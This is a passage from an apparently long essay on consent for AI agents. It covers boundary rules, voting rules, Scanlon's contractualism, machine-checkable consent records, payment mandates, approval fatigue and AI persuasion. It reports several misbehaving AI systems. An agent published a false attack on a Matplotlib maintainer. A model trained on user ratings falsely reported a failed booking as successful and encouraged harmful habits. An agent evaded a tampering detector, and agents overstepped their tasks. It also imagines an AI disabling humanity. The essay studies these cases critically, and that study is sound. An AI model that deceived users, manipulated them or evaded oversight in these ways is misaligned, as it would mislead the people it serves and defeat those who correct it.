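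A boundary rule handles much of the Matplotlib dispute well. The maintainers decide what goes into their library, so refusing the code wronged nobody, even if the agent's operator wanted it accepted. Accurate criticism of the refusal would have crossed no boundary either. The rule is harder to apply to the article itself. English and American law let people sue over false statements that damage their reputation, but some libertarians, including Murray Rothbard, argue that a reputation consists of other people's opinions, which nobody can own. Both sides accept that boundaries matter but disagree about whether they protect a reputation, and a machine would need to settle that before it could apply the rule to the article.

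The placement of the boundaries also determines whether the universal veto comes back. If a person's lungs are inside the boundary, the exhaust from every car driven through a town crosses thousands of boundaries, and any resident could stop the traffic. Boundaries loose enough to allow the traffic would also let a system do great harm without crossing any of them. D'Alessandro imagines an AI that acquires, by permissible means, a large share of the resources that civilisation depends on, and then refuses to sell them at prices people can afford. A rule that prohibits only trespass gives those people no more say than the baker had over his rival.

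### Wishes about other people's lives

Boundaries do not always settle whose objection counts, even in private matters such as what a person reads at home. People also have wishes about what others read, and in 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that, because of such wishes, letting each person decide their own private matters can conflict with what everyone prefers.

Sen imagined a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, whom he called Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. If each man has the final say over his own reading, Prude chooses not to read the book, and Lewd chooses to read it rather than leave it unread. Lewd therefore ends up with the book, but both men would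 rather Prude had it. If an assistant had to respect each man's control over his own reading and also do whatever both men preferred, every outcome would break one of its instructions.

Nozick's solution was to treat rights as limits on what others may do, rather than as a way to rank outcomes. Each man then decides for himself whether to read the book. Lewd reads it and Prude does not, although both would have preferred that Prude read it instead of Lewd. They could agree to that, but someone would have to check that Prude actually read the book.

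Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals it would be safe to give a powerful AI, thinks that wishes about other people become far more dangerous when one AI acts for everybody. He mainly criticizes a version of coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. In this version, a delegate for each person bargains over what the AI will do. Cederborg imagines a man who wants everyone else punished but will give that up for extra influence or resources. The worse the punishment he wants, the more the other delegates will give him to drop it. In another example, two people campaign for animals. Todd wants animals not to suffer, while Jeff wants people who eat meat punished. One person like Jeff would have far more power in the bargaining than a large number of people like Todd.

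A commenter objected that the threat loses its force if there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be for a person, because the others would then gain little by making concessions to avoid the worst outcome. Cederborg answered that a capable AI could always devise something much worse than the proposed compromise, and that his milder examples don't depend on such extreme outcomes.

Cederborg suggests giving each person special influence over wishes about them. For example, the AI would count a wish about Steve only if it amounts to concern for Steve's wellbeing, or if Steve would approve of counting it. He considers this kind of influence necessary for a safe AI, though far from sufficient.

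His condition resolves Sen's puzzle if neither man's wishes about the other qualify. Without them, Prude merely wants not to read the book and Lewd merely wants to read it, so Lewd gets it. The condition also handles the attack on Shambaugh, since a wish to see Shambaugh shamed is not concern for him and he would not approve of it. But it is hard to decide what counts as concern. Prude may sincerely believe that the book will corrupt Lewd, and an inquisitor may believe that torture will save a heretic's soul. If sincerity is enough, the condition lets the worst wishes count. If it isn't, the AI needs its own account of what is good for Steve, which a consent rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

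### Less than unanimity

Another way to weaken the veto is to let everyone vote and require less than full agreement. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan (not the philosopher who wrote on capacity with Brock) and Gordon Tullock compared voting rules by two kinds of cost. External costs are what a person can expect to suffer from decisions that others make against their wishes, and they fall to zero when everybody must agree. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise steeply near unanimity, when the last few people can hold out for a better deal. The best voting rule minimizes the sum of the two.

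Suppose 100 residents share a garden, and *k* of them must agree before an agent may change it. Let the external cost be 100 − *k* and the decision cost 400/(101 − *k*). The total is 400 at unanimity and 57 at a bare majority of 51, and it is lowest, at 39, when 81 residents must agree. If the stakes for the losers are 25 times as high, the external cost becomes 25(100 − *k*), and the total is lowest when 97 must agree. These figures are invented, but Buchanan and Tullock also expected people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property.

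Requiring slightly less than unanimity lets an agent act much more often. If each of 1,000 people objects with probability 1 percent, an agent that needs 98 percent of them to agree can go ahead more than 99 percent of the time.

But a majority vote doesn't measure how much each person has at stake. If 980 people outvote 20, the 20 may be the ones whose houses will flood. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. Those commenters didn't represent any particular group, but even if 90 percent had agreed with the agent, the article would still have been false and the harm would still have fallen on one man.

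Voting is perhaps better suited to choosing an agent's general rules. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the case for letting the people an AI affects decide which rules it follows. Reasonable people disagree about right and wrong, so nobody can show that any one set of rules is correct. A fair vote might then justify the rules politically when there is no theoretical justification for them.

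Voting might also produce better rules. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 101 people independently picks the better of two rules 60 percent of the time, the majority picks it about 98 percent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum are cautious about this argument, because real voters influence one another and the theorem could also apply to a panel of experts. People who lose the vote must live with an AI that follows rules they reject, and Steingrüber and Baum doubt that voting alone can keep this from being illegitimate coercion. They lean towards combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against a monopoly over AI.

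### Approving a system instead of each action

In *AI Has No Rights*, Hodel and Kotut (2025) propose that an AI system should ideally affect only people who have explicitly approved the system as a whole. The operator would first describe the system's purpose, data, risks and expected effects. The people it would affect, including those who will never use it, would then decide whether to approve it, for how long and on what conditions. Anyone it affected without approval, or in a way the approval did not cover, could file a complaint, and the operator might have to pay a fine or halt the system.

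Hodel and Kotut consider a teacher who wants a language model to write quizzes and grade essays. Parents, acting for the pupils, and school administrators read the teacher's statement and decide whether to allow this. The statement replaces hundreds of small requests with one, but each family can still refuse. If 30 families must all agree and each has a 3 percent chance of refusing, the teacher gets approval only 40 percent of the time. Hodel and Kotut suggest that where parents dislike a model's values, the school can add a second model from another provider or do without. A class can use both models, but no such compromise is available to a village that must choose between building a bypass and leaving a field as it is.

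Hodel and Kotut admit that their ideal is "practically infeasible". They offer it to challenge the idea that one system can suit everybody, which they think is equally unrealistic.

Shambaugh would have had grounds to complain, since neither he nor Matplotlib had approved the agent, but it is hard to see whom he could have complained to. The operator was anonymous and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. A right to object is of little use if people cannot find out who is responsible for an agent. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh called for rules that would identify AI agents, trace them to their owners and make operators liable.

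### Who decides what is reasonable?

Under Hodel and Kotut's scheme, a merely political or aesthetic dislike of a system might not be enough for a complaint. That means judging how good an objection is, as T. M. Scanlon did in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argued that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for general conduct that "no one could reasonably reject". He tested a principle by comparing the complaint of the person it burdens most with the complaints that others would have under the alternatives.

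A principle that let agents publish false personal attacks on anyone who turned down their work would fail, because Shambaugh could reasonably reject it and forbidding such attacks would burden the operator very little. He could not reasonably reject a principle that allowed accurate criticism of decisions about public software, since shielding every maintainer from criticism would be worse for everyone who depends on their work. The baker's objection to his rival fails for a similar reason. Of the approaches so far, this one separates the attack from fair criticism most clearly, and it also protects people who never object because they never hear of the plan.

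A weakness of Scanlon's test is that people often have the right to refuse for a bad reason or for none. Ana's neighbour is entitled to refuse to lend Ana her car because she dislikes Ana's shoes, and an agent that overruled her would wrong her. The test can allow for this if the agent first uses it to choose a rule about who has a veto, such as the rule that owners decide about their own cars. The agent would then have to respect the owner's actual answer even if it was foolish.

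Someone still has to decide which objections are reasonable, and *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that an AI could be a dangerous judge. Many rights-based theories, and many versions of contractualism, the family of theories that includes Scanlon's, forbid imposing serious harm on people without their consent. Every child will suffer serious harms in life and cannot agree to them beforehand, so some philosophers have concluded that having children is wrong. Contractualism seems safe at first because hardly anyone would accept a principle that required human extinction. But an AI that was completely certain that having children is wrong might treat everyone who disagreed as irrational and disregard their objections.

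The AI's next step would depend on how its designers had framed the duty. If it aimed to minimise all the violations it would ever commit, it might disable humanity now, before people could use it to help create vast numbers of new lives. If it were forbidden to commit a violation even to prevent later ones, it would probably have to rely on milder means, such as persuading people to stop having children. Both scenarios require an AI that is sure of a contested premise and powerful enough to act on it, so they are very different from a dispute over graph-drawing software. But they give designers a reason to treat consent as a limit on what a system does now, rather than as a score for it to improve over time.

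An absolute ban on any risk of serious harm would stop an AI from acting at all, just as requiring certainty about consent would stop Demski's robot. Banning only risks above a probability threshold lets the AI act, but D'Alessandro notes that when the AI must do one of two forbidden acts, this rule gives it no way to choose between them, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone.

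The agent that attacked Shambaugh faced no such dilemma. In its article, it attributed his refusal entirely to vanity and dismissed his objection without considering whether he had a good reason. An agent should not make the final decision on objections to its own conduct, and a person could have taken over at that point. According to the operator's account on The Shamblog, the agent did pass on comments about its code, and the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

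## How can consent be written down so that software can check it?

Most software records consent as a ticked box, perhaps with a date. Singh complained in 2022 that AI researchers had not studied consent, and that programs apply it in a "purely uninterpreted manner". In his example of the group photograph, Alice's agent can look up whether she ticked the box when she installed the app. But the tick doesn't show whether her friends have agreed, whether their agreement to last year's album covers this year's page, or whether one of them has since changed her mind. To check these things, the agent needs a record whose parts it can compare with what it is about to do.

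### The parts of a record

Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025) propose a record of consent that software can check in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*. In their model, rules protect what belongs to each person, such as her photographs, accounts or car, and consent lifts one of those rules. They accept that consent is partly a state of mind, but their record holds only outward acts, and the giver can change or withdraw her consent only by another outward act. Otherwise she could revoke it in her head and accuse the other party of a violation that nobody could have foreseen.

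Each consent record has five parts, ⟨*G*, *R*, *N*, *g*, *t*⟩. *G* gives consent, *R* receives it, *t* is the action, *g* is the goal *R* has stated for it, and *N* is the set of terms they have agreed. The terms normally include an authorisation and a commitment. The authorisation lets *R* carry out *t* after a starting condition comes true and before an ending condition does. The commitment obliges *R* to achieve *g* once it has carried out *t*. The two sides can also add prohibitions. For example, someone who borrows a car to move house might have to promise not to park it outside his present home, because the area is dangerous.

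If any of the five parts changes, the old consent no longer covers the act, but the passage of time alone doesn't end it. A parent who lets a child take the car and then goes to sleep is still consenting at midnight. That is reasonable for one evening, but a permission with no ending condition could stay active for decades, so designers should require every permission to have one.

A record starts in a state called Negotiating. If the two sides agree on terms it becomes Active, and if they don't it becomes Deferred and nothing changes. An active record can end in four ways:

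- Unrealised, if the ending condition arrives before anyone has acted
- Honoured, if both sides have fulfilled every term
- Violated, if someone has broken a term
- Renegotiate, if either side has withdrawn

Four algorithms move a record through these states. The first looks up who owns the thing the action affects. If the agent acts for the owner or already has permission, it doesn't need to ask. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the owner's name. The second sends the owner the request and the agent's stated goal, and opens a record. The third combines the first two and lets the agent act only if it needed no consent or has just obtained it. The fourth updates the active records as events occur.

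Apeiron and colleagues try this out on Facebook's Tag Suggestions, a feature that guessed who was in a photograph. The first version allegedly stored biometric data from people's faces without the consent that Illinois law requires. In the model, a user authorises Facebook to scan her photograph from when she uploads it until she deletes her account, and Facebook commits to suggesting a tag. Storing the biometric data is a separate action with its own prohibition, which nothing in the record lifts. So Facebook commits a violation when it stores the data, even though the user agreed to the scan that produced it. If Facebook had refused to go ahead without storing the data, the record would have been Deferred and Facebook could not have scanned the photograph either.

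This result depends on listing scanning and storing as separate actions. A company that recorded them as a single action, "process photo", would find no violation. Apeiron and colleagues worked through the case on paper, and they leave building the model into a real system and testing it with users for future work.

### One friend changes her mind

For simplicity, the model allows only one owner for each thing, so it gives the wrong answer for Singh's photograph if a programmer applies it directly. The picture is in Alice's account, so the first algorithm returns Alice, and her agent posts the picture without asking anyone else. Apeiron and colleagues leave group ownership for later research. A programmer could solve the problem by treating each friend's likeness as something she owns separately, so that the agent needs one record from every person in the picture. The record for a friend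 called Maya might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who consents? | Maya, for her own likeness |
| To whom? | Alice, acting through her agent |
| For what act? | Keeping this picture on Alice's public page |
| For what purpose? | Showing people the holiday |
| Until when? | 31 December, unless Maya withdraws sooner |
| On what terms? | No name tag, no passing it to other services |
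| On what information? | Maya saw the picture and a warning that strangers could copy it |

The last row is an addition, since the model has no place for what the giver knew.

Suppose Maya withdraws before the agent has posted anything. The fourth algorithm moves her record to Renegotiate and removes the permission. The other friends' records remain active, but the agent can't post the picture because it shows Maya. The agent could crop her out or ask whether she would accept a private page.

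Withdrawal after posting is harder to handle. If the record described the act as "posting the picture", posting it would fulfil every term and the record would become Honoured. That is a final state, and the fourth algorithm examines only active records, so Maya's message would have no effect. The table instead describes the act as keeping the picture on the page, so the record stays active as long as the picture is up. When Maya withdraws, the ordinary rule against showing her likeness applies again and the agent must take the picture down.

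Suppose instead that Maya had allowed other services to use the picture, and Alice's agent had sent it to a second agent that makes calendars. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when a user revokes consent partway through a job that several agents share, the revocation may not reach all of them. The problem is worse with robots, because they often cannot undo their actions. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how consent erodes as one robot passes a task to another, and proposes that robots verify consent while they work. In the calendar example, the second agent would check Maya's record just before printing, instead of relying on what the first agent told it last week.

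*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) deals with the related problem of agents that accept one another's terms of service. It proposes separate records of the terms, an agent's acceptance of them, and whether the agent then followed them. Programs can add entries to the log that holds these records but can't alter old ones, so people can check after a dispute which version of the terms an agent accepted.

All these schemes assume that the agent knows whom to ask. To find out who is in the picture, it may have to run face recognition on people who never agreed to that, which is close to what got Facebook into trouble. In its summary of the article *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent*, the IEEE Computer Society describes a similar problem with connected devices in homes and public places, which can collect data about people who have no relationship with the devices' operators. Alice can avoid the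 problem with the photograph by telling her agent who her friends are.

### Authority to agree for someone else

Alice might also want her agent to agree to things for her, such as a hotel's terms or a payment. She can give it that authority only over her own affairs. She can't authorise it to agree on Maya's behalf or to enter a business that has refused it. In March 2026 a US federal court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose shopping agent used Amazon accounts with the customers' permission. According to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*, the court held that a user's permission does not override a merchant's express prohibition.

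Lawyers have long experience with human agents, who must also act on incomplete instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to send a document so that it arrives by 10 a.m. and to spend at most $100. She hasn't named a carrier, so the agent has implied authority to choose one, and could reasonably pay $95 for a service it trusts more than a $75 alternative. If the agent pays $150, it has exceeded its authority and may have to cover the extra $50. A program has no money or legal personality, so someone else has to pay if it makes the same mistake.

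Under eIDAS 2, the European Union's updated rules on digital identity, a person's digital wallet can carry an attestation that sets out what an agent may do, for how long and up to what amount, in a form that the seller can check. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) gives the example of a statement that X may spend up to €100 on behalf of Y. Governments and companies are still putting the system in place.

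The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for the same purpose. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards, explains that existing payment systems are designed for a human to be present at checkout. Under AP2, the user first signs a mandate on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that the other parties trust to obtain her informed consent. According to the vendor Eco, if she will be away at checkout, she signs an open mandate that contains her limits, identifies her agent's cryptographic key, and has the shortest expiry date that leaves time for the task. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase, and the parties that verify the payment check it against every limit in the open mandate.

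If Alice signs a mandate for a hotel in Lisbon at up to €300, valid until Friday, a €280 room on Thursday passes, but a €320 room fails, as does a €280 room on Saturday. A €280 room that she can't cancel also passes, though she might have refused it. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* makes the same point about a $3,000 holiday, where the traveller has approved a budget but not each choice within it. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms that the merchant offered and the agent accepted, and stops expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

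A spending cap doesn't protect against a disloyal agent either. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and picks the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would break a duty of loyalty, but the software passes every check in the mandate. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

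When an agent exceeds its limits, the user's legal position depends on where she lives and who the other party is. Rida writes that in most European civil law, an act beyond the agent's powers does not bind the user unless the seller had good reason to think the agent had those powers. The user can then seek redress from the company that supplied the tool. American consumers have less protection against their banks. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that if a consumer gives an agent her account credentials, the law presumes that she authorised its transfers, even those outside the scope she intended. If she paid by credit card, she can still dispute charges for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss. American law has not settled what she can recover from the company that runs the agent.

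Meanwhile, companies are writing terms that make customers responsible for AI systems' mistakes. Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* reports that Target's terms treat whatever an authorised shopping agent buys as "considered transactions authorized by you", although customers can still return the goods. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes an AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its system's mistakes. Under a term like Target's, customers who authorise an agent are treated as consenting even to purchases they may have specifically ruled out, which a detailed record of consent ought to prevent.

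### What is a habitual yes worth?

The alternative to broad authority is to ask about each action, but people soon stop reading the questions. Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97 percent of its requests, up from 93 percent in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. For a better test, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

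These are the company's own figures, and it published them to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects and might have taken more care if they had been. But programmers describe similar habits. Of the 107 whom Salerno and colleagues asked, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time and 20.6 percent said they approved by default.

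A yes is evidence of what someone wants only if she would have said no to something she didn't want. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous, and that people approve 97 percent of the safe ones and, like Anthropic's testers, 86.4 percent of the dangerous ones. The share of dangerous commands among those they approve is

(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.009.

The users' approval has lowered the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If they had caught nine dangerous commands in ten, it would have fallen to 0.1 percent. The log looks the same in both cases. A company can still use a careless approval to decide who pays for the damage, but it learns almost nothing from that approval about what the user wanted.

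Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge a request, because a typical request shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In 105 of the 290 reports the paper examined, the user's review was part of the problem. In 80 of them, the user had switched to approving everything automatically.

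Setting rules in advance worked badly in the simulated day of agent actions that Yan describes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). None of the participants worked in software, and 7 of the 18 actions they supervised went beyond the task. People who decided on every action blocked about 60 percent of those seven, while people who had first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information blocked about 40 percent. The rule-setters chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved 67 percent of the actions that went too far. That figure leaves out actions blocked by a "never" rule, since the agent didn't ask about those. The groups also weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later. The rule-setters felt no less in control than the other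 participants, perhaps because writing a rule made them feel that the checking was already done.

An automated check doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. But it can only predict what the user would permit, and it often misjudges what she has already permitted. When the company tried an earlier version on 52 real actions in which its agent had overstepped, the check missed 17 percent. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as covered by something the user had said earlier. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. A record naming the actions the user had permitted would have given the check a better basis for comparison.

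### What a complete record leaves out

Maya's record can name the picture, the page and the end date, carry her digital signature and be unaltered, and still not show whether her consent was valid. She would have lacked understanding if she thought "public page" meant a page for Alice's friends; freedom if Alice was standing over her, waiting for her to tap the button; and capacity if she was on her fifth drink. The record would be identical in each case. It would also be identical if someone else had picked up her unlocked phone, or if Maya were twelve.

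The purpose in the record may also be false. Apeiron and colleagues deliberately let an agent state a different goal from the one it is pursuing, because people do this too. If Alice's agent gives its purpose as sharing the holiday when its real purpose is to advertise the hotel, the record can end as Honoured even though Maya has been deceived. Courts look beyond the record in such cases. Rida notes that the usual grounds for setting consent aside (mistake, fraud and duress) still apply when an agent is involved, and that the design of a screen that pushes people to click may be fraudulent.

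Designers could collect more evidence by asking Maya to say in her own words who will be able to see the picture, and storing her answer. They could also record that she agreed at two in the morning, four seconds after the request appeared, which would be a reason to ask her again the next day. A field marked "has capacity" would add much less, because whoever filled it in could have misjudged Maya's state at that moment.

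## Does agreement count when the system can influence it?

Even if Maya is sober, alone and fully informed when she agrees to the photograph, Alice's agent might have largely decided her answer by choosing when and how to ask. In July 2024 Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, described the general problem in a post called *Consent across power differentials*. A party with a lot of control over someone needs some sign of what she wants to be able to respect her wishes, but it can influence any such sign, even unintentionally.

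Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in a given setting. If she puts the paints on the table and leaves the football in the cupboard, the child will ask to paint. She can ask him what he would like to do, but she has more or less settled the answer. Kumar wonders whether she has any way to let the child really choose.

Advertisers and colonisers also have power over people, but they mostly pursue their own ends. Kumar sets these cases aside and asks what problem remains when the powerful party acts out of love or a strong sense of morality. He also thinks that asking and agreeing once is too simple a model of consent, because respecting someone includes leaving her room to change her mind and to notice things she couldn't have foreseen.

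His list of kinds of power includes physical force and the resources that supply it, the support of other people, the intelligence to predict and plan further ahead than the other party, speed, and knowledge the other party lacks. A commenter added power that carries over from one part of life to another, as when an employee worries that turning down her boss will hurt her career. An AI agent that reads its user's email has little physical force but a lot of speed and private knowledge.

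### Remove the power or use it well?

Kumar suspected that the only true solution might be to remove differences in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly. One commenter agreed, noting that powerful people who dislike flatterers still end up surrounded by them, because flatterers learn to disguise their flattery. Another suggested that the stronger party should avoid learning too much about the weaker one. A parent who doesn't know what a teenager is up to isn't tempted to interfere. Knowing less about a particular user would also make an AI agent less able to work out which wording will get that user to say yes.

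Other commenters thought that differences in power often cannot or should not be removed. An adult who gave up all power over a small child would be abandoning a duty to look after the child. One commenter proposed that the stronger party build a detailed model of the weaker party, correct it whenever that person does something unexpected, and negotiate with the model as an equal. But some people, especially young children, have no settled preferences to model. Another commenter would want a superintelligence that cared about its user to steer them away from dangers too complex for them to understand, as a babysitter distracts a baby who is heading for trouble. This commenter argued that the user would agree if they were as clever as the machine.

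This is hypothetical consent, which may justify distracting the baby but isn't permission. The commenters who defend a duty of care are surely right about babies. Their argument is much weaker for an adult user, because the machine itself would be deciding that she is too limited to choose, and if it can steer her answers, it can also produce the evidence for that judgement.

### How much does a yes tell?

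Suppose an agent proposes a plan to 200 people, and half of them would endorse it if they thought it over. The agent can ask neutrally, or press them by saying that everyone else has agreed and the offer closes tonight.

| | Neutral wording | Pressing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Yes from the 100 who would endorse the plan | 90 | 95 |
| Yes from the 100 who would not | 10 | 70 |
| Total who say yes | 100 | 165 |
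| Chance that a yes means endorsement | 90% | 58% |

The last figure is 95 divided by 165, or about 58 percent. Before the agent asked anyone, the chance that a given person would endorse the plan was 50 percent, so a yes to the pressing question raises it by only 8 points. People who would endorse the plan are 9 times as likely to say yes as people who would not when the wording is neutral, but only about 1.4 times as likely when it is pressing. If a babysitter can get a yes from any child to anything, the ratio is 1, and she learns nothing from the yes about what the child would endorse.

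If acting without consent does four times as much harm as acting with it does good, an agent should act only when the probability of consent is above 0.8. Of the two questions, only the neutral one produces a yes that meets this threshold, but 65 more people say yes to the pressing one. A company that tests twenty wordings and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate will therefore tend to choose a pressing one, even if nobody there meant to press anyone.

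### How persuasive are AI systems?

Consent can still count when someone has influenced it. A surgeon who explains why she recommends an operation influences her patient, but her explanation may also make the patient's consent better informed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses the term "AI manipulation" only for covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. But an open argument can also persuade people before they have had time to check it.

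In June 2026, researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions reported four experiments on persuasion, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a human or an AI system, assigned at random, and participants weren't told which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

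The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The systems also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

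The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for a restricted one. When more of a persuader's claims were false, people were hardly more likely to suspect it of making things up.

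In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a professional canvasser. But when the researchers asked participants about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

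The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody asked them to give an agent permission to act. Still, an agent that argues for its plan just before asking for permission is likely to get some agreement that won't last.

Consent can also be flawed even when persuasion doesn't change the person's decision. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a set of nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people, measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. If Alice's agent falsely tells Maya that all her friends have agreed, it has treated her badly even if she would have said yes anyway.

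### Training a system on approval

An AI system may learn to pressure people without anyone asking it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that training a model on whether it convinced its users can make it more persuasive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket, and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

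In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded it for that, even when they made up only 2 percent of users. It behaved properly with the rest. Adding safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behavior. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The model saw background text that described each simulated user as gullible or independent, so vulnerable people may be harder for a model to spot in real life. But if 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a random check of 100 conversations would include only about two with them.

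### When the preferences themselves change

So far the plan's opponents have said yes while keeping their real opinions. A stronger influence changes what people want. Philosophers call one form of this adaptive preference, which means coming to want only what one can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasts the fox with someone who deliberately trains himself to want less. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, so it is poor evidence that he is better off without grapes.

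Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme showed them that life could be different. If asked before the programme whether they accepted their situation, they might sincerely have said yes.

However, it is risky to dismiss a preference because of how it formed. Everyone's preferences are shaped by their past, and a powerful party could call any inconvenient one adaptive. Nussbaum proposes securing certain options for everyone, such as good health, and letting people decide whether to use them. An AI system could similarly keep alternatives available and visible even when its user seems content without them.

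Designers usually model a person's preferences as a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the AI's actions can change that rule. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first scores being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, showing him the theories for three rounds earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over any period longer than two rounds, the AI's best policy is to convert him.

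Using Bob's original preferences throughout prevents that, but if he started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one and pull him back whenever he lost interest. Using his final preferences is worse, because the AI could do anything to Bob that he would later approve of. Bob's later approval therefore can't show that the influence was legitimate, since the influence may have produced it.

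Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious lets the AI act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have would rate the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. This gives each of Bob's possible selves a veto, and like the veto for everyone affected by an action, it often rules out every action. The numbers alone also can't show whether the influence is acceptable, because they would fit a boy who hates piano lessons at first and is later glad of them, and many people would approve of that influence.

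Systems other than chatbots can also have this kind of influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users in which changing people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed in their posts.

### Separating the question from the action

One technical response is to stop an action from affecting its own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes that at each step the system pick two actions independently, using the same policy. It carries out one, asks its supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

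Suppose an assistant can sort its user's email, which she rates at 6, or play her favourite song, which she rates at 4. The song puts her in such a good mood that she adds 5 to whatever she rates next. If she rates the action the assistant has just taken, the song gets 9 and the email 6, so the assistant learns to play the song. Under decoupled approval, her good mood raises both ratings equally on average. If the assistant plays the song half the time, the email averages 8.5 and the song 6.5, so the email keeps the 2-point lead it had in her original ratings.

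Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world where an agent collected apples and could corrupt its own feedback by pushing some blocks. An agent trained in the standard way pushed those blocks in 78 percent of episodes and collected few apples. The best decoupled agent pushed them in 6 percent, the same rate as an agent whose feedback could not be corrupted. Penalising detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector.

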